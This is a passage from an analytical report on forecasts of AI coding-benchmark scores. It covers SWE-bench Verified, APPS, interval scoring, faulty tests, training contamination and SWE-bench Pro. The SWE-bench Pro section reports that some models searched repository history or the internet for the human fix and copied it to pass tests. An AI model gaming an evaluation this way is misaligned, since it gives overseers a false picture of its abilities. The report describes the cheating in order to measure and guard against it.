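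Even on the favourable reading, this is weak evidence for polynomials. Polynomials have no ceiling, so a curve that reaches 80% in November 2025 will soon go past 100%. Many people were also guessing about SWE-bench at the time, so somebody was bound to be close. In the same discussion, another participant expected to lose a bet unless the benchmark was beaten within a month.

### Was progress too slow in 2025, or just uneven?

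Several forecasters who expected steady exponential growth in the odds of solving a task predicted similar scores for the end of 2025. Those scores were too high, though the assumed growth rate looks reasonable in hindsight.

Kaliaperumal fitted a straight line to the log-odds of 14 SWE-bench Verified scores from October 2024 to July 2026. The odds of solving a task grew about 5.8-fold a year. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 49%, this rate gives about 89% at the start of 2026, close to the 87% and 88% forecasts, and 95% in late July, close to Opus 5's actual 97%.

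Scores fell below the long-run trend in 2025, then rose above it in 2026. From December 2024 to the end of 2025, the record score rose by 0.51 to 0.95 in log-odds, depending on the starting score. In the first seven months of 2026, it rose by about 2.0.

This argument has some weaknesses. Kaliaperumal's line explains only 78% of the variation, and its data mix companies' own scores with independent ones. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 is entered at 76.8%, its score with the plain scaffold, which makes progress in 2025 look slower than it was. Log-odds are also very sensitive near the ceiling, so the 15 tasks between 94% and 97% count for as much as the difference between 50% and 67%. If contamination helped with even a few of those 15 tasks, much of the apparent acceleration in 2026 could disappear.

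### Were these forecasts better than the survey?

On SWE-bench Verified, the extrapolation was about as accurate as the survey, and the scenario was less accurate than either:

| Forecast | Published or closed | Target date | Forecast score | Result | Result minus forecast | Same in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2025 survey | January 2025 | end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −0.55 |
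| Pimpale and colleagues, high elicitation | February 2025 | January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | −6.1 | −0.46 |
| Pimpale and colleagues, plain scaffold | February 2025 | January 2026 | 54% | 74.4% | +20.4 | +0.91 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | −10.5 | −0.66 |

The extrapolation was one point more accurate than the survey, a difference of five tasks out of 500, and it was made with a few more weeks of news available. Using the more favourable 85% from the paper's introduction would increase the difference to only three points. *AI 2027* was based on the latest information and covered the shortest period, but it had the largest error among the forecasts of the best score. The comparison is a little unfair to it, because a forecast for the end of the year benefits from any strong model released in the autumn.

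All the forecasters had also seen the same rapid rise in scores during 2024, so their forecasts are not independent. Their agreement is therefore only weak evidence of a common bias.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores on two of the survey's other benchmarks. For January 2026, they predicted 66% on Cybench with high elicitation; the survey's median was 62% and the result was 82%. On RE-Bench they predicted 0.73; the survey's median was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They had no high-elicitation data for RE-Bench and warned that their forecast might be too low. Their formula only extrapolated from the available scores, while survey respondents could also consider that developers had barely started trying to raise RE-Bench scores.

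## Were the forecasters' intervals the right width?

A forecaster who gives a range as well as a median is claiming to know how far off the median might be. On code benchmarks, the ranges seem to have been roughly the right width, but there are very few results to compare them with. On some other AI benchmarks, forecasters' ranges were far too narrow.

The simplest check is coverage, the share of stated intervals that contained the result. But coverage doesn't measure how wide the intervals were or how far off the misses were. A forecaster asked for 80% intervals could reach exactly 80% coverage by answering "between 0% and 100%" on four questions out of five and giving a range sure to miss on the fifth.

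### The interval score

Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe a measure that takes both into account. They had COVID-19 forecasts in mind, but it works for any numerical forecast. For an interval from l to u,

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the result falls outside the interval)

where α is the probability that the forecaster left outside. The distance is zero if the result is inside, and lower scores are better. For a quartile range, α is 0.5, so each point of distance costs 4. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2 and each point costs 10.

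The factor 2/α gives forecasters a reason to state the range they believe. Raising the upper end of a quartile range by one point always adds one point of width, but it reduces the penalty by four points if the result is higher still. The change is therefore worth making only if the chance of such a result is more than a quarter, so the best upper end is the forecaster's own 75th percentile. By the same reasoning, the best lower end is their 25th percentile.

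On the APPS introductory problems, the 2022 and 2023 results were inside the quartile ranges, so the scores are just the widths. In 2024 the range was 11.9 points wide and the result was 7.4 points above it, which gives 11.9 + 4 × 7.4 = 41.5. The table adds two Metaculus crowds that forecast the best SWE-bench Verified score of 2025:

| Forecast | Quartile range | Result | Inside? | Interval score |
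|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, 2022 | 6.5–19.5% | 7.08% | yes | 13.0 |
| APPS, 2023 | 32.9–54.6% | 54.5% | yes | 21.7 |
| APPS, 2024 | 67.9–79.8% | 87.2% | no | 41.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, December 2024 crowd | 74.5–85.4% | 80.9% | yes | 10.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Harvard student group | 90.5–96.9% | 80.9% | no | 44.8 |

The 2023 APPS result was 0.1 point below the top of its forecast range. If it had been 0.2 points higher, coverage on APPS would have dropped from two out of three to one out of three, but the interval score would have risen by only 0.4. This makes the interval score a better guide when there are so few results.

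The three APPS scores average 25.4. A forecaster who knew nothing and answered "25% to 75%" every year would have averaged 90.2. Wider ranges wouldn't have helped the crowd overall. Doubling the distance from each median to its quartiles would have lowered the 2024 score to 27.8 but raised the average to 32.4, and the 2024 result would still have fallen outside the widened range.

One weakness of the interval score is that any result inside the range gets the same score, even if the median was 12 points off, as it was in 2023. Bracher and colleagues therefore recommend a weighted version that also counts the error of the median. With one quartile range and a median, it is

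(½ × error of the median + ¼ × interval score) / 1.5

which gives 3.8, 7.6 and 11.5 for the three years of APPS. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses the same measure, with 50%, 80% and 90% intervals, to grade automated forecasting systems.

If the highest leaderboard scores (47.3%, 68.44% and 87.2%) had counted instead of the official APPS results, all three would have been above the crowd's quartile ranges. The crowd's average interval score would have been 80.9, worse than the 66.3 for forecasting "25% to 75%" every year. Whether the APPS crowd's ranges look sensible or useless therefore depends on what counted as a single attempt, which is disputed.

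### The survey's 80% intervals

The AI 2025 survey offers many more intervals. Respondents could add an 80% credible interval to each numerical forecast, and between 35% and 39% of those who answered a question gave a valid one. Epoch AI reports how many of these held the result:

| Question | Valid intervals | Share that held the result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
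| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern about technology | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| AI companies' revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

The OSWorld coverage figure may be out of date, because Epoch AI doesn't say whether it recalculated the figure when it corrected the result. The corrected result was further from the median forecast of 60%, so fewer intervals may have contained it.

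Over the five benchmarks together, 81% of the intervals held the result, which looks almost perfect. For all seven questions, the share was 77%.

These totals are much weaker evidence than they seem. The 146 intervals for SWE-bench Verified are not independent tests, because they all forecast the same result. Respondents had also read much of the same news, so they tended to be right or wrong together. If a laboratory had released its model that scored 94% in December 2025 instead of April 2026, many of the 146 intervals would have missed.

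If we treat the intervals as independent, the standard error for SWE-bench Verified is 3.3 points. Coverage of 87.0% would then be significantly above 80%, which would suggest that the respondents' intervals were too wide. The same calculation for revenue would show that their intervals were far too narrow. Respondents could have made both errors on these two questions, but their intervals can't be both too wide and too narrow in general.

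A standard formula shows how much information is lost. If the correlation between any two respondents' hits and misses is ρ, then n intervals are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 146 intervals are worth about nine. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two.

Treating each question as a single observation is safer. The seven coverage figures average 76.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 87%. That range is consistent with good calibration, but also with 80% intervals that contain the result only 70% of the time. Even this calculation overstates the precision, since all seven questions were about AI in the same year.

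### Why 87% doesn't prove good calibration

Epoch AI's table doesn't include the widths of the intervals, so it can't distinguish a well-judged range from a very cautious one. Three made-up 80% intervals for SWE-bench Verified show why this matters:

- 75% to 95% holds the result of 80.9% and has an interval score of 20.
- 84% to 92% misses the result by 3.1 points and scores 8 + 10 × 3.1 = 39.
- 50% to 100% holds the result but scores 50.

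The last interval counts as a success for coverage and the middle one as a failure, although the middle one was more informative and scored better.

The 100% ceiling also made it easier for an interval to contain the result. Because a score can't exceed 100% and a record can't fall, an interval from 72% to 100% would have been almost certain to contain the result for a forecaster who started from o3's 71.7%, even though its stated confidence was only 80%. Any interval that ended near 100% contained the result as long as its lower end was no higher than 80.9%. The coverage for SWE-bench Verified therefore depends heavily on how many forecasters put their lower end at least seven points below the group's median of 88%.

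Revenue had no such ceiling and had the lowest coverage of the seven. This fits the idea that the ceiling helped, but the median revenue forecast was also much further off, at about half the true figure.

An accurate median forecast doesn't guarantee good coverage. The median for FrontierMath was only 0.7 points off, yet coverage was lower than for SWE-bench Verified, where the median was 7.1 points off. On FrontierMath, the low forecasts made before o3 and the high ones made after it cancelled out in the median, but coverage depends on whether each person's interval contained the result.

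### How many results would a real test need?

For independent questions with 80% intervals, the standard error of the coverage is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), where n is the number of questions. Measuring coverage to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 62 questions.

The number of questions needed to detect that intervals are too narrow depends on how far their coverage falls short. If a group's 80% intervals contain the result only 60% of the time, a test at the usual 5% significance level needs about 36 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall. If the true coverage is 70%, it needs about 137. A survey with seven numerical questions a year would take about five years to reach 36 and almost twenty to reach 137, or longer if forecasts for the same year tend to be wrong together.

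The record of code forecasts is far smaller. Besides the five quartile ranges in the table, there is one from the Metaculus question on when SWE-bench Verified scores would pass 90%. The actual date fell within that range, so four of the six ranges contained the outcome. Forecasters with perfectly calibrated ranges would do at least this well about a third of the time, and two of the six ranges were forecasts of the same result.

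### When forecasters' ranges were far too narrow

A contest on other benchmarks shows what badly overconfident ranges look like. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 people took part, and they predicted the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The first results came in June 2022:

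| Benchmark | Central forecast | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | no |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | no |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% | yes |
| CIFAR-10 (classifying images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% | yes |

The forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20% on MATH, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. If 20% was the upper end of their 90% interval, the miss of about 30 points alone adds about 600 to the interval score, because each point outside a 90% interval adds 20.

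Their longer-term forecasts were no better. For June 2025, they predicted a median of 52% on MATH, with a range of roughly 40% to 60%. The record had almost reached that median by June 2022, and by June 2023 it was 69.6%, above the top of the range.

Timing also affected the MATH result. Google published Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, on the day of the deadline. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. Even so, the range should have allowed for a large jump, because few people had yet tried to improve scores on the benchmark.

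The ranges were narrow partly because Hypermind's software limited how widely participants could spread their probability on some questions. This limit doesn't fully explain the problem, though. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to predict the 2026 MATH score using a tool without the limit, and Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast.

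Forecasts improved the following year. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) compares his predictions for June 2023 with those of several groups. The results were at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, and the Metaculus crowd did about as well. The Hypermind forecasters' range for MMLU was again far below the result. Steinhardt had warned that their median of 72.5% seemed too low, since combining two existing methods should already give about 74%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%. He thinks most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval needs to be, and he credits practice for his wider ranges.

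Forecasting practice in other fields doesn't seem to be enough to make intervals the right width. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the eventual outcomes on MATH and MMLU probabilities of only 9.3% and 7.2%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI experts gave them 21.4% and 25%.

### Does the code record resemble the MATH contest?

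On the official results, the code forecasts mostly did not repeat the large underestimate seen on MATH. In log-odds, the MATH forecast for 2022 was 1.94 too low. The largest official miss on APPS was 0.90, in 2024, and the survey's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 0.55 too high. The errors on code went in both directions.

The MMLU forecast for 2022 was only 0.44 too low in log-odds, a smaller error than any of the three on APPS, yet the result was still outside the 90% interval. An error of that size is quite ordinary for a benchmark forecast made ten months ahead, so the main fault was that the interval was too narrow.

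If *CodeT*'s 47.3% had counted, the 2022 APPS forecast would have been off by 1.89 in log-odds, almost exactly as much as the MATH forecast. But *CodeT* was already out when the APPS question opened, so forecasters who missed it needed to search the literature better, whereas the MATH forecasters needed to allow for a breakthrough that hadn't happened yet. A wider interval would have helped in both cases.

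### Metaculus's wider record on AI

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) gives a better idea of how well crowds forecast AI in general, because it draws on a larger set of questions. It analyses the 69 resolved questions of the 111 that Open Philanthropy commissioned. The questions covered benchmarks, computing power, numbers of research papers and economic measures such as share prices.

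For each question, Prieto found the percentile of the crowd's distribution at which the result fell. If the crowd's distributions are unbiased and the right width, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. A statistical test over all 69 questions showed no clear departure from an even spread.

The overall figure hides two errors that partly cancel out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of papers. The quartile ranges show the same split:

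| Type of question | Questions | Result inside the quartile range | More progress than the range | Less progress than the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 10 | 15 | 7 |
| Everything else | 37 | 21 | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 15 | 23 |

The forecasters' ranges contained 31 of the 69 results, or 45%, which is close to the ideal 50%. On the 32 benchmark questions alone, they contained 31%, and almost half the results were above the range. If these questions were independent, well-calibrated ranges would do this badly only about 2% or 3% of the time. But they weren't independent, because several were about the same benchmark on different dates.

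Many of the benchmark ranges were extremely narrow because forecasters assumed the current record would stand. On one question about detecting objects in images, the quartile range was 0.3 points wide. A new paper beat the record about a month after the question closed, and the result was 1.1 points above the range.

Part of this narrowness may come from how Metaculus combined the forecasts. Prieto scored a version that, according to Metaculus, gave more weight to people with better records and then "extremised" the result, making it more confident than the ordinary community median. On at least one question about language models, this version had a much narrower peak than the ordinary community forecast. The APPS ranges appear to come from the ordinary version, so they may not have this problem.

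Two of the benchmark questions concerned WikiSQL, which tests a form of code generation, turning a question in English into a database query. The best score was 87.80% at both resolution dates, below both quartile ranges. The range for June 2021 missed by 0.01 points, and the range for February 2023, which began at 90.5%, missed by 2.7 points. Including these two questions would bring the code forecasts to four hits out of eight, the share expected of well-calibrated quartile ranges, though eight questions are far too few to mean much.

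The crowd's overall accuracy was modest. Its logarithmic score averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Spreading probability evenly over the allowed range scores 0, and about 70% of the forecasts did better than that. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder than usual, or that forecasters may have put in less effort despite the prize money.

He found no link between accuracy and the number of forecasters, but these crowds mostly had between 25 and 100 members. The APPS crowds had only six and seven, so his finding is only weak evidence that their size didn't hurt their accuracy. He also found that when a forecast was too optimistic, the result was more often below the crowd's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the crowds were well calibrated, results would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below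 the 10th. The optimistic forecasts therefore needed much longer lower tails, even where the quartile ranges looked about right.

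## How far did flawed tests and leaked answers shape the results?

Two faults in SWE-bench Verified affected scores in opposite directions. Some of its tests reject correct solutions, which lowers scores, and models had seen some of its answers in training, which raises them. The faulty tests may explain most of the gap between the AI 2025 survey's forecast of 88% and the year's top score of 80.9%, but the leaked answers make this hard to confirm.

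### What was wrong with the tests?

The record on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slowdown. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

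The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One issue is a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails immediately.

In 26 tasks the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, one human fix resolved three issues in a mathematics library, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that one but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

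OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The other 362 tasks may also have faults, but o3 solved them consistently, so those faults can't have lowered scores much.

### How high could a score go?

The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A system that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. If that was really the highest possible score, the survey's median forecast was impossible, and the record at the end of 2025 was less than 3 points below the limit.

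Epoch AI had earlier estimated, in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the top five systems on the leaderboard had solved, checked 40 by hand, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that 35% rate to all 85 gave an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark. Also applying it to tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved gave 10%.

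Most of the disagreement is about how often a hard task is faulty. If 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks were faulty, that would be about 48 tasks, or 9.7% of the benchmark, which matches Brand and Denain's upper figure. Brand and Denain's small sample doesn't fully explain the difference, because the 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 40 runs from about 22% to 50%, below OpenAI's rate. If anything, OpenAI's tasks should have been faulty less often, because o3 could solve some of them some of the time.

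A difference in standards is more likely. OpenAI had at least six people looking for faults in each task, and one person noticing a fault was enough. But Brand and Denain also judged tasks strictly, because they wanted an upper limit on the error rate, so OpenAI's figure isn't obviously the better one.

Epoch AI later found that 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model, which is also hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 83.6%. Some models must have passed tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered faulty. Epoch AI's SWE-bench page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although it still cites the estimate of 5% to 10%.

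### Had the models seen the answers?

OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the web framework used in the task, had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

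OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task's description, tests and human fix, and could try different prompts over 15 turns. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed about the task. For the worst cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away in its questions.

All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that one fix had added, after seeing only a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had changed, and quoted a code comment verbatim. Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave details of a task's description and its fix from little more than the task's ID.

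This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much their scores benefited. OpenAI says that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but it gives no figures for this or for how many tasks each model could reproduce. A model that can recite a fix when prompted might have solved the task without having seen the fix.

According to Brand and Denain, nearly half the tasks come from Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. The fixes are therefore part of the public code that companies train on, so a model could learn them without seeing the benchmark and without anyone cheating.

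Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the argument that public data makes such benchmarks invalid. Press (2026) points out that scores start near 0%, which they wouldn't if models had memorised the answers. Claude 2's score of 1.96% in 2023 supports this, because the fixes were public then too. But later models may remember fixes that a weaker model didn't, and OpenAI's examples all come from models released about two years after Claude 2.

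### What do scores above the ceiling mean?

Scores have since gone well past 83.6%, starting with the 93.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Claude Opus 5 has the highest score in Vals AI's independent tests, at 97.0%. It failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty.

Models could therefore score above the supposed ceiling. They may have memorized what the tests required, or guessed it from naming conventions in the surrounding code. OpenAI accepts that a model might guess the name `get_annotation`. Some tasks its reviewers counted as faulty may also have been solvable by a good programmer.

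Anthropic tried to rule out memorisation as the main explanation for Mythos Preview's score. According to hugobowne's SWE-bench notes, Anthropic had a Claude model estimate the probability that each solution was memorised. The model looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and ignored similarities that any competent solution would have. *Benchmark Contamination*, from the same notes, reports that Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead however strictly Anthropic filtered out suspicious solutions.

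This makes it less likely that the improvement over earlier models came from copying. It is weaker evidence about the 93.9% itself, because contamination that helped every model would raise all their scores without changing the gap between them. A search for copied text could also miss a model that remembered only the name `get_annotation` and wrote its own code for the function.

After Anthropic's announcement, Press wrote on Hacker News that SWE-bench Verified was "now saturated at 93.9%" and that models with lower scores still had room to improve. Other users replied that this didn't answer OpenAI's complaint about tests that reject correct solutions. One of them argued that a model scoring 90% is clearly better than one scoring 40%, but that nobody can tell whether the gap between 90% and 93% comes from reasoning or recall. That seems right, so anyone forecasting the last few points is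 partly forecasting the effect of contamination.

Uncertainty about the ceiling also affects attempts to measure progress from scores. In a discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, one commenter converted SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons. At a 50% success rate, these rose from 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 to 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview. The commenter had never published the method because the benchmark seemed to saturate well below 100%, and unless the saturation point was known, the results could be "really anything".

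Log-odds have the same problem. The rise from Opus 4.6's 80.8% to 93.9% is a gain of 1.3 in log-odds if a perfect score is possible, but 2.7 if the ceiling is 95% and scores are measured as a share of that ceiling.

### Did the 88% forecast misjudge the models or the test?

The answer depends on how many of the 82 faulty tasks the best system of 2025 had passed. Its 80.9% corresponds to about 404 solved tasks, and a score of 88% would have required 440. The more of these were faulty tasks, the fewer of the 418 sound ones the system had solved:

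| Faulty tasks passed | Share of sound tasks solved at 80.9% | Share needed for 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | more than 100% |
| 31 | 89% | 98% |
| 50 | 85% | 93% |

The middle row is probably the most realistic, because GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had called almost impossible. That row assumes that those 31 were among the 82 and that the record-holder, Claude Opus 4.5, solved about as many.

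On that assumption, the record would have been about 89% on the benchmark without its faulty tasks, almost exactly the median respondent's forecast for the whole benchmark. If 10% of the tasks were faulty, which is Epoch AI's upper estimate, and Opus 4.5 failed all of them, it solved about 90% of the rest. If only 5% were faulty, it solved about 85% of the rest.

So respondents may have estimated the models' ability roughly correctly but misjudged the test. The main reason to doubt this is contamination, because memorized answers could also have helped Opus 4.5 on the sound tasks. If they did, its real ability was lower than these percentages suggest, and respondents did expect too much of it.

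The forecast still counts as a miss. The survey asked for the published score, and respondents could have allowed for faulty tasks.

The survey's rule on contaminated scores could have changed the official result, but OpenAI's evidence about Opus 4.5 appeared almost two months after the year ended. The one example OpenAI published for that model would not have justified an adjustment anyway, because it shows that the model remembered a fix but not that its score was much too high.

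### Would maintainers have accepted the solutions?

Tests can also be too lenient, which raises scores. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers of some of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written solutions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions.

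Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, reviewed 296 AI solutions to 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The solutions came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each solution. METR told them to ignore missing tests because it hadn't asked the models to write any.

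METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose solutions were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than test scores, compared with 35 points lower before it.

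The maintainers rejected some solutions for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, which the benchmark wasn't meant to measure. But they also found solutions that had passed the tests despite failing to fix the issue or breaking other code.

METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style.

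Forecasters might care more about whether the gap between test scores and acceptance rates is growing. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. So there is little evidence that test scores have been rising faster than code quality.

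METR's study also offers a check on OpenAI's claim that many tests reject correct solutions. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed solutions to 27 tasks and found a valid solution for only one task. That proportion looks much lower than OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks out of 138.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI checked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether they had rejected one. Most solutions that fail a faulty test may still be wrong for other reasons, especially if they come from weaker models. The maintainers also rejected a third of the human fixes, so they would probably have rejected some AI solutions that worked. The sample is also small, and one task in 27 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 19%.

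### How do laboratories' choices affect the record?

After its audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. OpenAI had some interest in the outcome, because Anthropic held the record at the time. But its criticisms also covered its own models, and anyone can check the examples it published.

In a forecast of the best published score, a leading laboratory's decision to stop reporting can lower the result, because the record may stay where it is while models improve. Other choices can raise the result, such as leaving out tasks, using the most favourable scaffold, or publishing only the benchmarks on which a model does well.

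The size of these effects is clearer on SWE-bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended. The company Scale AI created it with longer and more varied tasks, and its public part has 731 of them in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. For CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran several models with the same plain scaffold:

| Model | Plain scaffold | OpenAI's Codex | Laboratory's own figure |
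|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

The laboratories report that GPT-5.4 is ahead by 4 points, but it is behind by 6 points with the plain scaffold. For the older GPT-5, CAIS reports a gap of about 25 points between the plain scaffold and Codex.

Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks and let them submit answers repeatedly. Telling a model whether each answer was correct helped more on SWE-bench Pro than on most other benchmarks in the study, possibly because the model could try different readings of a vague task until one passed the hidden tests. The AI 2025 survey's rules would have excluded a score obtained this way.

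### Did SWE-bench Pro solve the problem?

When OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, it had already found some contamination in that benchmark, but less than in SWE-bench Verified. No model could reproduce a complete SWE-bench Pro fix word for word.

Answers could also leak during the test. A project's files normally include a record of every change, and CAIS found that models could search this history, or the internet, for the human fix. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that more capable models might find other ways to cheat. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

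Scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This is a gain of 2.6 in log-odds, compared with 1.5 on SWE-bench Verified over the thirteen months to November 2025. Better scaffolds and copied answers could explain some of the rise, so it would be a poor basis for extrapolation.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task, and their review identified 249 broken tasks.

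The two reviews imply a ceiling of about 75% to 77%, higher than the 70% obtained by subtracting 30% from 100%, because not every fault makes a task harder. Some tests check so little that an incomplete solution can pass. The agents judged this to be the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Excluding those tasks, the agents found faults that could block a correct solution in 23.3% of tasks and the engineers in 24.7%, so the two reviews agree much more closely than their totals suggest.

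The best score of 80.3% is above that range, just as later scores on SWE-bench Verified were above 83.6%. The best system must have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks whose tests were expected to reject correct solutions. On both benchmarks, counting faulty tasks gave too low a limit on what models would score.

Some people had objected to SWE-bench Pro much earlier. The post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* appeared the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. One participant in the discussion later audited the full set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, sometimes because the tests required the exact class names used in the human fix. The upper estimate is close to OpenAI's figure for tasks that block correct solutions. The participant had reported the faults to the benchmark's public repository and received no reply.

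## What did forecasters change as scores neared the ceiling?

At the start of 2026, forecasters began to replace percentage scores with measures that have no fixed maximum. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, AI 2026, which closed on 25 January 2026 and resolves on 31 December. Respondents again predicted benchmark results, revenue and public opinion, and could also predict "uplift", roughly the amount by which AI speeds up people's work. For software engineering, the survey replaced the 2025 question about the best score on SWE-bench Verified with one about how quickly METR's time horizon doubles.

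### What does a time horizon add?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the time horizon because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits an S-curve to the results. If a task takes people t hours, the curve can be written as

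P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

A two-hour horizon is a level of task difficulty, and doesn't mean that the system can work unattended for two hours or that it has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

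Time horizons appeal to forecasters because they are measured in hours, which have no upper limit. METR has found that the horizon grows roughly exponentially, so a forecaster can extend a straight line through its logarithm without guessing where the curve levels off. Bad guesses about that level caused much of the error in the 2025 forecasts of SWE-bench Verified.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the ceiling by combining each model's results on many benchmarks, 37 in January 2026, into a single score. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models approach top scores on the old ones. A forecast of the index also implies forecasts for the benchmarks in it. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, worked out that an index score of 169 corresponded to about 85% on the three original tiers of FrontierMath. She expected the actual score to be nearer 80%, because progress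 usually slows as a benchmark approaches saturation.

### How does the doubling-time question work?

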